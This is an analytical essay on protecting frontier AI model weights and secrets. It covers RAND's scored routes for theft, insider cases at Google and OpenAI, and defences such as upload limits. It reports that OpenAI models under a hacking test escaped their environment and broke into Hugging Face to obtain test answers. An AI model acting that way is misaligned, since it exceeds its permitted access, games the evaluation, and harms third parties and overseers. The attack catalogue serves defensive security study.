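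SP 800-171 and the self-assessments are still enforceable, so the law firm Troutman (2026) advised contractors not to "stand down", but to expect the Pentagon to remove requirements for outside certification from existing contracts. The Pentagon is also carrying out some assessments itself. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. This is unsurprising, because many respondents were companies that would have had to pay for certification.

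Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the suspension by saying "compliance doesn't equal security". She wanted to replace checks at a single point in time with something more continuous. She also complained that CMMC was all about data and didn't mention how to protect a manufacturing line. That gap is serious for a bolt maker, whose machines an attacker could stop, but it hardly affects the comparison with AI labs, where the question is who can steal information.

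In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create CMMC, argued against loosening the standard. By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

So Aschenbrenner's remark is plausible for a bolt maker that has controlled drawings and follows the rules, but probably wrong for one that only has to meet the 15 basic requirements. A random contractor could be either kind, and since most contractors assess themselves, the Pentagon doesn't know how good their security is.

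### How trading firms keep a secret

Quantitative trading firms use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. Aschenbrenner admired them for keeping secrets that could be explained in an hour's conversation, but he does not say how they do it. A rule about laptops would not help much, because employees can remember the secrets.

To keep a strategy secret, firms commonly limit its details to the people who work on it, restrict access to the code and watch for unusual copying. They also pay extremely well. Many have contracts that stop departing employees from joining a competitor for months or even a year or more, often while the firm continues to pay them. By the time they can start a new job, some of what they know is out of date.

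When secrecy fails, the firms sue. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two of its own former traders, alleging that they had taken a valuable strategy, later revealed to involve options in India. Jane Street had become suspicious partly because its profits from the strategy fell. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the parties settled that December. Even the firms Aschenbrenner holds up as examples have trouble keeping their secrets, and we mostly hear about the successes from firms that are still in business.

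AI labs could copy some of this, and the internal secrecy looks like the easiest part. Other parts would transfer less well:

- Someone who uses a stolen trading strategy has to trade in the same market, where the original owner may notice. A foreign lab could use a stolen training method in private for years.
- A trading firm can take a rival or a former employee to court. This is not much of a threat to an intelligence service.
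- Trading strategies often lose their value quickly, which is why a year's delay is worth paying for. Some training methods would lose value too, but others remain useful for several generations of models.
- California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and several of the leading labs are based there.

The trading firms' methods also do little to protect model weights, which a lab can guard with technical barriers that would be useless for protecting an idea. A lab needs to protect both its ideas and its weights, and a firm that is very good at one could be quite bad at the other.

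### The five standards compared

The entries for trading firms describe common practice, which varies by firm. The defence contractor is one that holds controlled information and meets CMMC Level 2.

| Standard | Insiders | Access to the key asset | Outside testing | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average startup (SL1) | Basic training, then trust | Relevant groups of employees, with a log | None required | Amateurs (OC1) |
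| Careful startup (SL2) | Outside the threat model, despite logs and training | The full development team, on servers only | Review and attempted break-in by an accredited firm, plus a bug bounty | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) |
| Trading firm | High pay, limits on joining rivals, monitoring and lawsuits | People who work on the strategy | Varies, and firms seldom publish it | Competitors and departing staff |
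| Defence contractor (CMMC Level 2) | Screening before access, and training on insider threats | Authorised users who need the information | Occasional government assessments while the second phase is on hold | None specified |
| SL3 | Regular screening, monitoring and a dedicated insider threat programme | A limited number of people, through interfaces that make copying hard | An elite team with access to the code and employee credentials | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) |

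## How outsiders could reach the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. The researchers included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. Five of the methods depend on bribery, extortion, planted staff and similar tactics. An outsider could try the other 33 without recruiting anyone at the lab.

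### How to read the scores

The five classes of attacker run from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5). A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The experts assumed a victim at SL1, but if a route is meant to defeat a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, they assumed the victim had that defence too.

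A high score therefore means only that the route would probably work against a lab with ordinary startup security, not that it would work against a frontier lab. An attack also counts as a success if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, though breaking into a random laptop with no useful permissions would not count.

The scores reflect both whether an attacker could carry out the attack and whether they would be willing to. Military takeover of a data centre scores only 2 even for OC5, although RAND thinks it would not be too difficult for an army. The score is low because of the drawbacks for the attacker, including likely retaliation.

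Repeated attempts raise the odds, so a route with a 30% chance of success per attempt (a score of 2) has an 83% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts.

| Group | Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Flaws with a fix the victim hasn't installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Known flaws without a complete fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
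| | Individual flaws unknown to the vendor (zero-days) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Stolen credentials | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Credentials left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks on access control | Weak encryption or identity checks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
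| | Deliberate weaknesses (backdoors) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Bugs in the access control software | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Stolen secrets that a whole system relies on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ways around access control | Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Less secure ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| AI-specific flaws | Flaws in AI software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
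| | Tampering with AI suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Prompts that make a model run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Working out the weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Training another model on the answers (distillation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Isolated networks and eavesdropping | Reaching machines with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Reading signals that devices give off (side channels) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
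| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical entry | Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Planted USB sticks and similar devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Access to staff devices elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Defeating electronic locks and cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Break-in by an armed team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
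| | Takeover by an army | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppliers | Services and equipment the lab uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Outside code in the lab's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Vendors with access to the lab's data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Of the 38 routes, an amateur has a better than 20% chance of success with ten, while a top-priority state operation has a better than 60% chance with 29.

### Software flaws and stolen credentials

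A software flaw can let an attacker run their own code on someone else's computer. Old flaws are the cheapest to use. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind SamSam, a program that locked victims' files until they paid, broke into systems through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. They had reportedly made $5.9 million by 2018.

Zero-days are more valuable because the vendor doesn't know about them and has no fix. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each. An OC1 operation, with a budget of $1,000, can't afford one, while an OC2 operation could just about buy the cheapest. The scores rise accordingly, from 1 for OC1 to 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. In an earlier RAND study, zero-days lasted a median of five years before an outside party found the same flaw. Even security companies are vulnerable. The spies behind Operation Triangulation used four zero-days against the iPhones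 of employees at Kaspersky, an antivirus company.

Having dozens of zero-days is a separate route because it defeats defences that work against an attacker with one or two. A company that loses one barrier might still be protected by a second barrier and by software that watches for intruders, but an attacker with 50 zero-days may well have one for each. RAND expects the Chinese government to see most flaws reported from China before anyone fixes them, because Chinese law requires people to disclose them to the state first.

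Attackers often don't need a flaw, because a stolen password, key or login cookie is enough. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber by deceiving an employee, and got past two-factor authentication with the same kind of deception. Tricking staff scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 for attackers at OC3 and above, making it the easiest route in the table.

Hackers have also used this kind of deception on people who work on AI. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign by a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. From July they used the names of two former US officials to invite experts onto a fake policy panel or ask for help with a Senate report on AI export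 controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to steal the recipients' passwords.

Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. The group targeted fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted to learn how the US makes AI policy, not to steal technology. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that anyone has tried to steal weights, but the same approach could work on a lab's engineers.

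### Open doors and forgotten copies

Access control systems decide who may open what. Attacking them directly is hard, and none of the four routes that do so scores above 2 for OC3. But a successful attack can do damage far beyond the first victim. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, which issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The resulting false certificates exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

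Attackers would usually rather get around a defence than break through it. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token gave access to more than the company intended. That is about 27 times the size of Kimi K3's weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes. Exploiting a misconfiguration scores only 3 even for the strongest states, presumably because attackers can't count on finding one.

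Companies deliberately create some ways around their own security. They need a procedure for people who lose their security keys, and they may give a few people in operations or the legal department emergency access to everything. RAND was particularly worried about emergency access because it bypasses many other defences and some of the people who have it know little about technology.

Forgotten copies are a more serious problem for a lab, and score 5 for both OC4 and OC5. Training leaves behind checkpoints, snapshots of the weights at various stages, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and never delete it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had a similar problem when a thief stole an employee's laptop that held copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel, which made the security of the main database irrelevant.

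### AI software, isolated networks and buildings

AI labs use a lot of new, fast-changing software, which RAND thinks is probably less secure than what most engineers are used to. Attackers have exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to compromise models, read sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If a model can run code, an attacker may also be able to write a prompt that gets it to run the attacker's code.

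A lab could respond by air-gapping its most sensitive machines, so that they have no network connection to the outside. This helps a great deal, but people still have to carry data in and out. The security firm ESET identified 17 families of malware that, over 15 years, had used USB devices to reach such machines, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. Supposedly isolated networks also communicate with the outside by accident. One expert told RAND that tests of classified networks picked up unintended communication about 300 times a year.

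Spies can also pick up the sounds or radio signals a device gives off, or measure changes in its power use. The CIA once listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. Many experts consider side channels like these too slow to leak terabytes of weights, but they can leak the much shorter key that decrypts the weights.

Marc Andreessen's remark about bribing the cleaners also has a similar precedent. Thieves posing as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, installed devices that recorded what people typed, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Attackers can also get at a laptop outside the office, in a hotel room or an employee's home, and states can inspect devices at an airport. Violence is rarer, but robbers incapacitated the guard and took servers in the fourth break-in in two years at a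 Chicago data centre.

### Attacks through suppliers

A lab can secure its own systems well and still lose its weights because of a supplier's mistake. It buys chips, rents data centres, uses outside chat and login services, and builds its software largely from free components that strangers maintain. An attacker who gets into one popular supplier may reach thousands of its customers.

In the best-known supply-chain attack, hackers went through SolarWinds to reach Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which supply many AI labs, as well as the Pentagon and CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. An attack can also pass through more than one supplier. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta through one of its vendors, and then used Okta to get access to 366 companies whose logins it manages.

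Attackers can get in through a supplier that sells nothing related to computers. Thieves exposed the financial information of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, after getting in through its heating and air conditioning contractor. SL3 therefore requires a lab to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, in which RAND explicitly includes air conditioners.

Free components are harder to police because there may be nobody under contract to look after them. In one case, an attacker slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models, and used it to collect sensitive data from machines that installed that version. In 2024 someone discovered a backdoor that a maintainer had unknowingly included in a common Linux utility.

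In the 2024 scores, amateurs get only a 1 for attacks through outside code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts in 2025 considered software supply chain attacks feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs (OC1). The experts thought hardware attacks would be much harder for the two weakest classes, which lack physical access and connections with manufacturers. The 2025 ratings aren't strictly comparable with the 2024 scores, because the later experts were considering the theft of algorithmic secrets and rated each route differently, but the ratings do suggest that the 1 is too low.

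### What takes a state, and where the experts disagreed

RAND says that eight routes are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though its table lists nine. The discrepancy may come from military takeover, which doesn't score above 1 until OC5. The other eight are backdoors, working out weights from a model's answers, side channels, defeating electronic locks and cameras, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-ins, planted staff, and gaining leverage over the lab as an organisation. "Infeasible" here means a 20% or lower chance of success, so a lab can't completely rule out these routes for weaker attackers.

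Most of these routes need something that a criminal gang can't buy for $1 million in a few months. To plant a backdoor in a widely used product, for example, an attacker needs influence over the company that makes it. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. They weakened its products and read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Physical attacks on protected chips need specialists who regularly carry them out, and an armed team needs a sponsor who can bear the consequences if the police catch the team.

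The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers, eavesdropping and human recruitment, and about what OC4 and OC5 can do. Side channels and large stocks of zero-days were especially contentious. Most agreed only that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific routes were. Their views on how hard it is to work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

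Some of this disagreement probably comes from the experts' different careers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that never became public, but they may also favor such rooms because they are used to working in them. Either way, the scores for OC4 and OC5 are the least reliable in the table, and they matter most for the claim that states could steal from the labs.

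### From a foothold to the weights

Few of these routes lead all the way to the weights, so a real attack strings several together. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with outdated media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. The intruder used the flaw to record the employee's password, and then used the password to reach sensitive company material. A similar attack on a lab would have roughly four stages:

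1. The intruder gains a foothold, usually one employee's account or computer. Prompt updates close the known flaws, and hardware security keys defeat fake login pages.
2. The intruder looks for accounts with more permissions. This gets much harder if each account can reach only what its owner needs. SL3 also adds automatic detection of unusual behaviour, and honeypots, which are decoys that no employee has a reason to touch.
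3. The intruder tries to get from the office network to a machine that holds the weights. Keeping them on a few dedicated machines, with no stray copies, leaves little to find. Multiparty authorisation, a rule that a sensitive action needs more than one person's approval, means that a single stolen account is not enough.
4. The intruder tries to read the file. At SL3, even authorised users have to go through an interface that makes copying hard. SL4 adds confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator, so taking over the machine no longer reveals the weights.

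The intruder would still have to move the file out. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step for protecting weights, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

An attacker must pass every stage, which helps the defender. With an 80% chance at each of four independent stages, an attacker would pass all four only 41% of the time. That figure is too low in practice, because an intruder who fails can often try again, and one who finds a forgotten copy on a laptop can skip the last two stages. The stages may not be independent either, since one flaw in a widely used product can open several of them. For this reason, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

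### Why the 2024 scores may be too low

RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very rapidly: tricking staff, cracking passwords and the five AI-specific routes. It didn't mark any of the four that rely on software flaws. Weak attackers scored low on zero-days because finding one took rare skill and buying one took money, but AI models can now find new flaws without human help.

The clearest evidence is a breach in July 2026, described in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had entered its production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not yet released. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability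 in an environment with limited network access, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

The intrusion reached datasets and credentials, and neither company described a theft of closed weights. But the models moved from a restricted test environment into another company's production systems without a human hacker directing them, and OpenAI afterwards reported a previously unknown flaw to the vendor responsible. RAND classifies attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation. This classification is much less informative if a model can do the work of those people.

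The scores for OC1 and OC2 probably need the largest increases. OC5 already has a 5 for all four software routes, so AI can't raise those scores, whereas an amateur has only a 1 for individual zero-days. A lab that planned for criminal gangs might now face attacks that RAND expected only from states. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so amateurs couldn't have rented the same combination, but they will presumably have access to comparable models before long.

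Vendors can also use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own products. States can no longer keep those flaws in reserve once they are fixed, so AI could eventually reduce the advantage of the strongest attackers.

A flaw still has to be fixed after it is found, and that can be slow. RAND mentions one that took Microsoft months to repair properly, although attackers were already using it on a large scale. Once a fix is released, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and target customers who haven't installed it. RAND notes that attackers already exploit some flaws in remote-access software within days of a fix, so the 21 days that SL2 allows for updating production systems now looks too long. A frontier lab can use its best models to search its own code before outsiders have access to those models, but it has to wait for its suppliers to fix everything else it runs.

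## Employees, recruits and other insiders

The remaining five of RAND's 38 routes to the weights go through people. An attacker can bribe an employee, extort one, get an accomplice hired, gain leverage over the lab as an organisation, or exploit access that the lab has granted too freely. RAND's experts were very worried about insiders, and its main recommendations included cutting the number of people with access to the weights and setting up insider threat programmes.

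An outside hacker spends most of an operation getting access that some employees already have. An insider also knows where the weights are, which systems raise alarms and which colleagues approve requests without reading them. If Saunders was right that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken GPT-4, a spy would have needed to recruit only one of them.

RAND estimates that an amateur has at most a 20% chance of succeeding by any of the five routes, while a top-priority state operation has a more than 60% chance by every one.

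### How an attacker gets an insider

Bribery is the most familiar method. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network. That is as much as RAND budgets for an entire OC3 operation. The employee reported the offer and the FBI arrested the man. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes how two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents, and how one of them, Abouammo, took payments from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

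A million-dollar bribe may not tempt a researcher whose shares are worth several times that, but it might tempt a contractor. Situational Awareness raises the possibility of a Chinese lab offering a $100 million job to someone who knows all the secrets. Such an offer would not need to be a bribe, since changing jobs is legal.

Extortion can work on people who would refuse a bribe. A government can threaten an employee's relatives who live within its reach, or threaten to reveal something embarrassing about the employee. It can also pressure the whole company, for example by threatening to shut it out of the country's market or by detaining a visiting executive.

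Planting staff has become more plausible since remote work became common. North Korean programmers have taken remote jobs at hundreds of American companies under stolen or invented identities, mostly to earn wages for the regime. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing with the SEC, the American securities regulator, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

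Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence that anyone has been pressured. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because Anthropic reported it as a fact. But Anthropic doesn't say in the quoted passage who the applicants were, whether it hired any of them, or whether they wanted weights or just a salary.

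An attacker using the last route doesn't need to recruit anyone if the lab gives a contractor, business partner or new employee more access than the job requires. Excess access also makes the other four routes easier, because the attacker has more people to choose from.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Aschenbrenner cited the arrest of Linwei Ding, an engineer and Chinese citizen who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Prosecutors announced four counts of trade secret theft against him in March 2024 (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*).

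According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, beginning in May 2022. He first copied their contents into new documents, and Google's monitoring did not detect the uploads. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but they did not include a model's weights.

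A few weeks after the first upload, a Chinese AI company offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He later spent months in China raising money for it, and in 2023 he founded his own company, all while working for Google. The indictment also describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as though he was there.

Google first noticed him uploading files in early December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he no longer had any confidential material. He didn't mention his earlier uploads. Later that month he resigned, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google learned only after he resigned that he had presented himself to investors there as the chief executive of a start-up. It then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found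 the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made about 19 months before.

Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that the files were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

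The verdict established the theft, but it doesn't mean that Chinese intelligence sent him. Most of the evidence suggests he was an entrepreneur who wanted to use Google's methods in his own business. The case is worrying for labs because the theft required so little. Five hundred documents are tiny compared with a frontier model's weights, so an alarm that looks for very large transfers would not have noticed them. A second, careless upload and his own publicity exposed him.

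### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The second case is still before the court, and almost everything known about it comes from prosecutors or OpenAI. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September.

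The accused is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The complaint states that he had no authority to use the room, but that office cameras had filmed him near it several times that month. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. On 5 October it filmed him going in and looking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

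Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, treats that visit as a continuing security failure because OpenAI said it had restricted his access during the investigation. But OpenAI was coordinating with the FBI over when to dismiss him, so it may have let him in to gather evidence. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him.

Alfozan faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He is not charged with espionage or theft, although the US director of national intelligence linked the case to the "global super intelligence race" when the department announced it. He has pleaded not guilty.

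Prosecutors have since made much broader allegations:

- His computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many of which may discuss trade secrets, Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports.
- He had AI-generated transcripts of some of them, sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).
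- A member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom, and he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. This comes from a court memo that ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes.

The memo also says that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of parental leave. If the recordings do run through September, the recorder behind the television can't have made most of them, because it had been there for only about two days. OpenAI's search would then have detected only the end of the operation.

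His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and none to support speculation that he was working for Saudi Arabia. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held in October, after the Saudi consulate offered to pay bail of any amount, but in November allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives the hearing date as 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

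OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights, but the investigation was still under way and OpenAI had an interest in reassuring people. The statement also doesn't cover what people said in the room, and encrypting the weights would not protect a conversation about how OpenAI plans to train its next model.

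OpenAI found the recorder because it has a specialist team that sweeps rooms for hidden devices, which hardly any startup has. But if prosecutors are right, an engineer with no work reason to be in the executives' conference room was still able to record meetings there for weeks.

### Defences, from hiring to leaving

Before hiring someone, a lab can check identity documents in person, call former employers on phone numbers it finds itself, and ask about debts and outside business interests. These checks work best against applicants who misrepresent themselves. They would probably have done little about Ding, whose offer from China came three years after Google hired him. RAND's SL3 calls for regular screening, which can also cover changes after hiring. Governments can investigate people much more thoroughly when they grant security clearances.

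The second step is to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. Suppose each authorised person has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them. With *n* people, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999^*n*. The third step is multiparty authorisation, which means a thief also needs an accomplice. The figures below assume that any two dishonest people could approve each other's requests.

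| People with access | Chance of at least one thief | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. Requiring a second person's approval helps far more when few people have access. The real risk is higher than the table shows, because a state that recruits one employee may deliberately go after a second, and busy colleagues may approve requests out of habit. The system therefore has to show the second person exactly what they are approving, and it must not let anyone change the two-person rule alone.

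Aschenbrenner wanted several people to sign off before anyone could run any code. That would slow research far more than requiring approval only for copying the weights or changing who can access them. Neither rule would have stopped Ding from reading documents he needed for his job, or someone from listening to a meeting.

Monitoring is meant to catch thefts that these limits don't prevent. Systems log who opened what, and software flags unusual behaviour, such as an employee copying files from a project they don't work on. But thieves are rare, so most of the people flagged may be innocent. If a lab has 5,000 employees, five of them thieves, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, investigators will have about 50 innocent people to look into and at most five guilty ones. They need to combine different kinds of information before they accuse anyone. Google had a badge record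 that placed Ding in the office and evidence of uploads from China, but nobody put these together until after he had resigned.

The labs have been hiring people with experience of this work. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that its head of corporate security since August 2025 is Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, and says it has strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring. These hires show that the labs now take the threat seriously and are spending considerable money on it. It is much harder to judge how well the teams work, because they would rarely publicise a success or a failure.

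Finally, when someone leaves, the lab should immediately close their accounts and collect their devices. It should also review their activity over the previous several months, since many people who take files do so before they resign. A signed promise is a poor substitute for this review. In Ding's case, Google had one weeks before it looked at his earlier uploads.

Aschenbrenner went further and expected that staff would eventually have to accept "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". A private company in California has little legal power to impose such limits. Even a perfect exit procedure can recover only files and devices, so researchers take the training methods they remember to their next job.

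### Nationality, surveillance and whistleblowers

Both Ding and Alfozan are foreign citizens, and some people conclude that labs should treat foreign staff as the main danger. They are partly right, because a government has more power over a citizen whose parents live under its rule than over an American with no ties to the country. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's human resources staff told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. If they did, they were wrong to dismiss the subject.

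But nationality is very weak evidence about any particular employee. Nearly all foreign researchers are honest, even if the proportion of thieves among them is somewhat higher. Abouammo, the convicted Twitter employee, was an American citizen, and so was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. Screening by nationality would have missed both. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for some jobs that require a security clearance.

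The Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. It ended the program in 2022, after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had accused it of treating scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

Driving such people away would harm the labs. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that among top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. If many of them left, some would take their knowledge to Chinese competitors, which is what the vetting was supposed to prevent. It seems better to apply the same checks to everyone with a given level of access, and to look at conduct, finances and possible pressure instead of nationality. Some unfairness would remain, because questions about relatives abroad would still mostly affect foreigners.

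Employees who know that software scans their messages may stop discussing half-formed ideas, and good researchers may leave because they can easily find another job. The monitoring team also becomes an attractive target, since a spy on the team could learn which employees are in debt or unhappy and how to avoid setting off alarms. A lab can limit these problems by concentrating its monitoring on the systems that hold weights and sensitive research, and by having someone outside the team audit what the team looks at.

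Monitoring could also deter whistleblowers, and much of what the public knows about poor lab security came from insiders such as Saunders and the people who told the New York Times about the 2023 hack. Tools that detect a spy copying documents will also detect an employee collecting evidence of a safety problem, and a company can call either a leak. Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI over his firing was partly about what counts as a leak.

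A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Labs could go further by giving staff a channel to regulators or the board that the insider-risk team cannot read. A spy could misuse this channel to leak a few secrets, but not terabytes of weights.

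## Getting terabytes out unnoticed

An intruder or dishonest employee who reaches the weights still has to get a very large file out of the data centre. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, notes that the file can leave only physically, for instance on a hard drive carried out of the front door, or through the data centre's internet connection. Guards and searches deal with the physical route. For the internet connection, a lab can use an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time.

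A limit on outgoing data does little to protect most secrets, because a password or a customer list is small enough to fit under any limit a business could work with. But model weights take up terabytes, while a page of text takes up about three kilobytes, so a lab can allow enough outgoing data to answer its users and still make the weights very slow to steal.

Many other defences try to keep intruders away from the weights and are of little use once someone gets through. An egress limit still works after a break-in, because it doesn't depend on identifying the intruder or the stolen data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

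An upload limit has to be out of the intruder's reach, so it shouldn't run on the servers that hold the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) suggests using outgoing cables that physically can't carry more than a set rate, with several independent devices counting the data. Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025.

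### How long a theft takes

If a file has size *S* and the lab permits an outflow of *R* per day, the theft takes *T* = *S* / *R* days. If the defenders have the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

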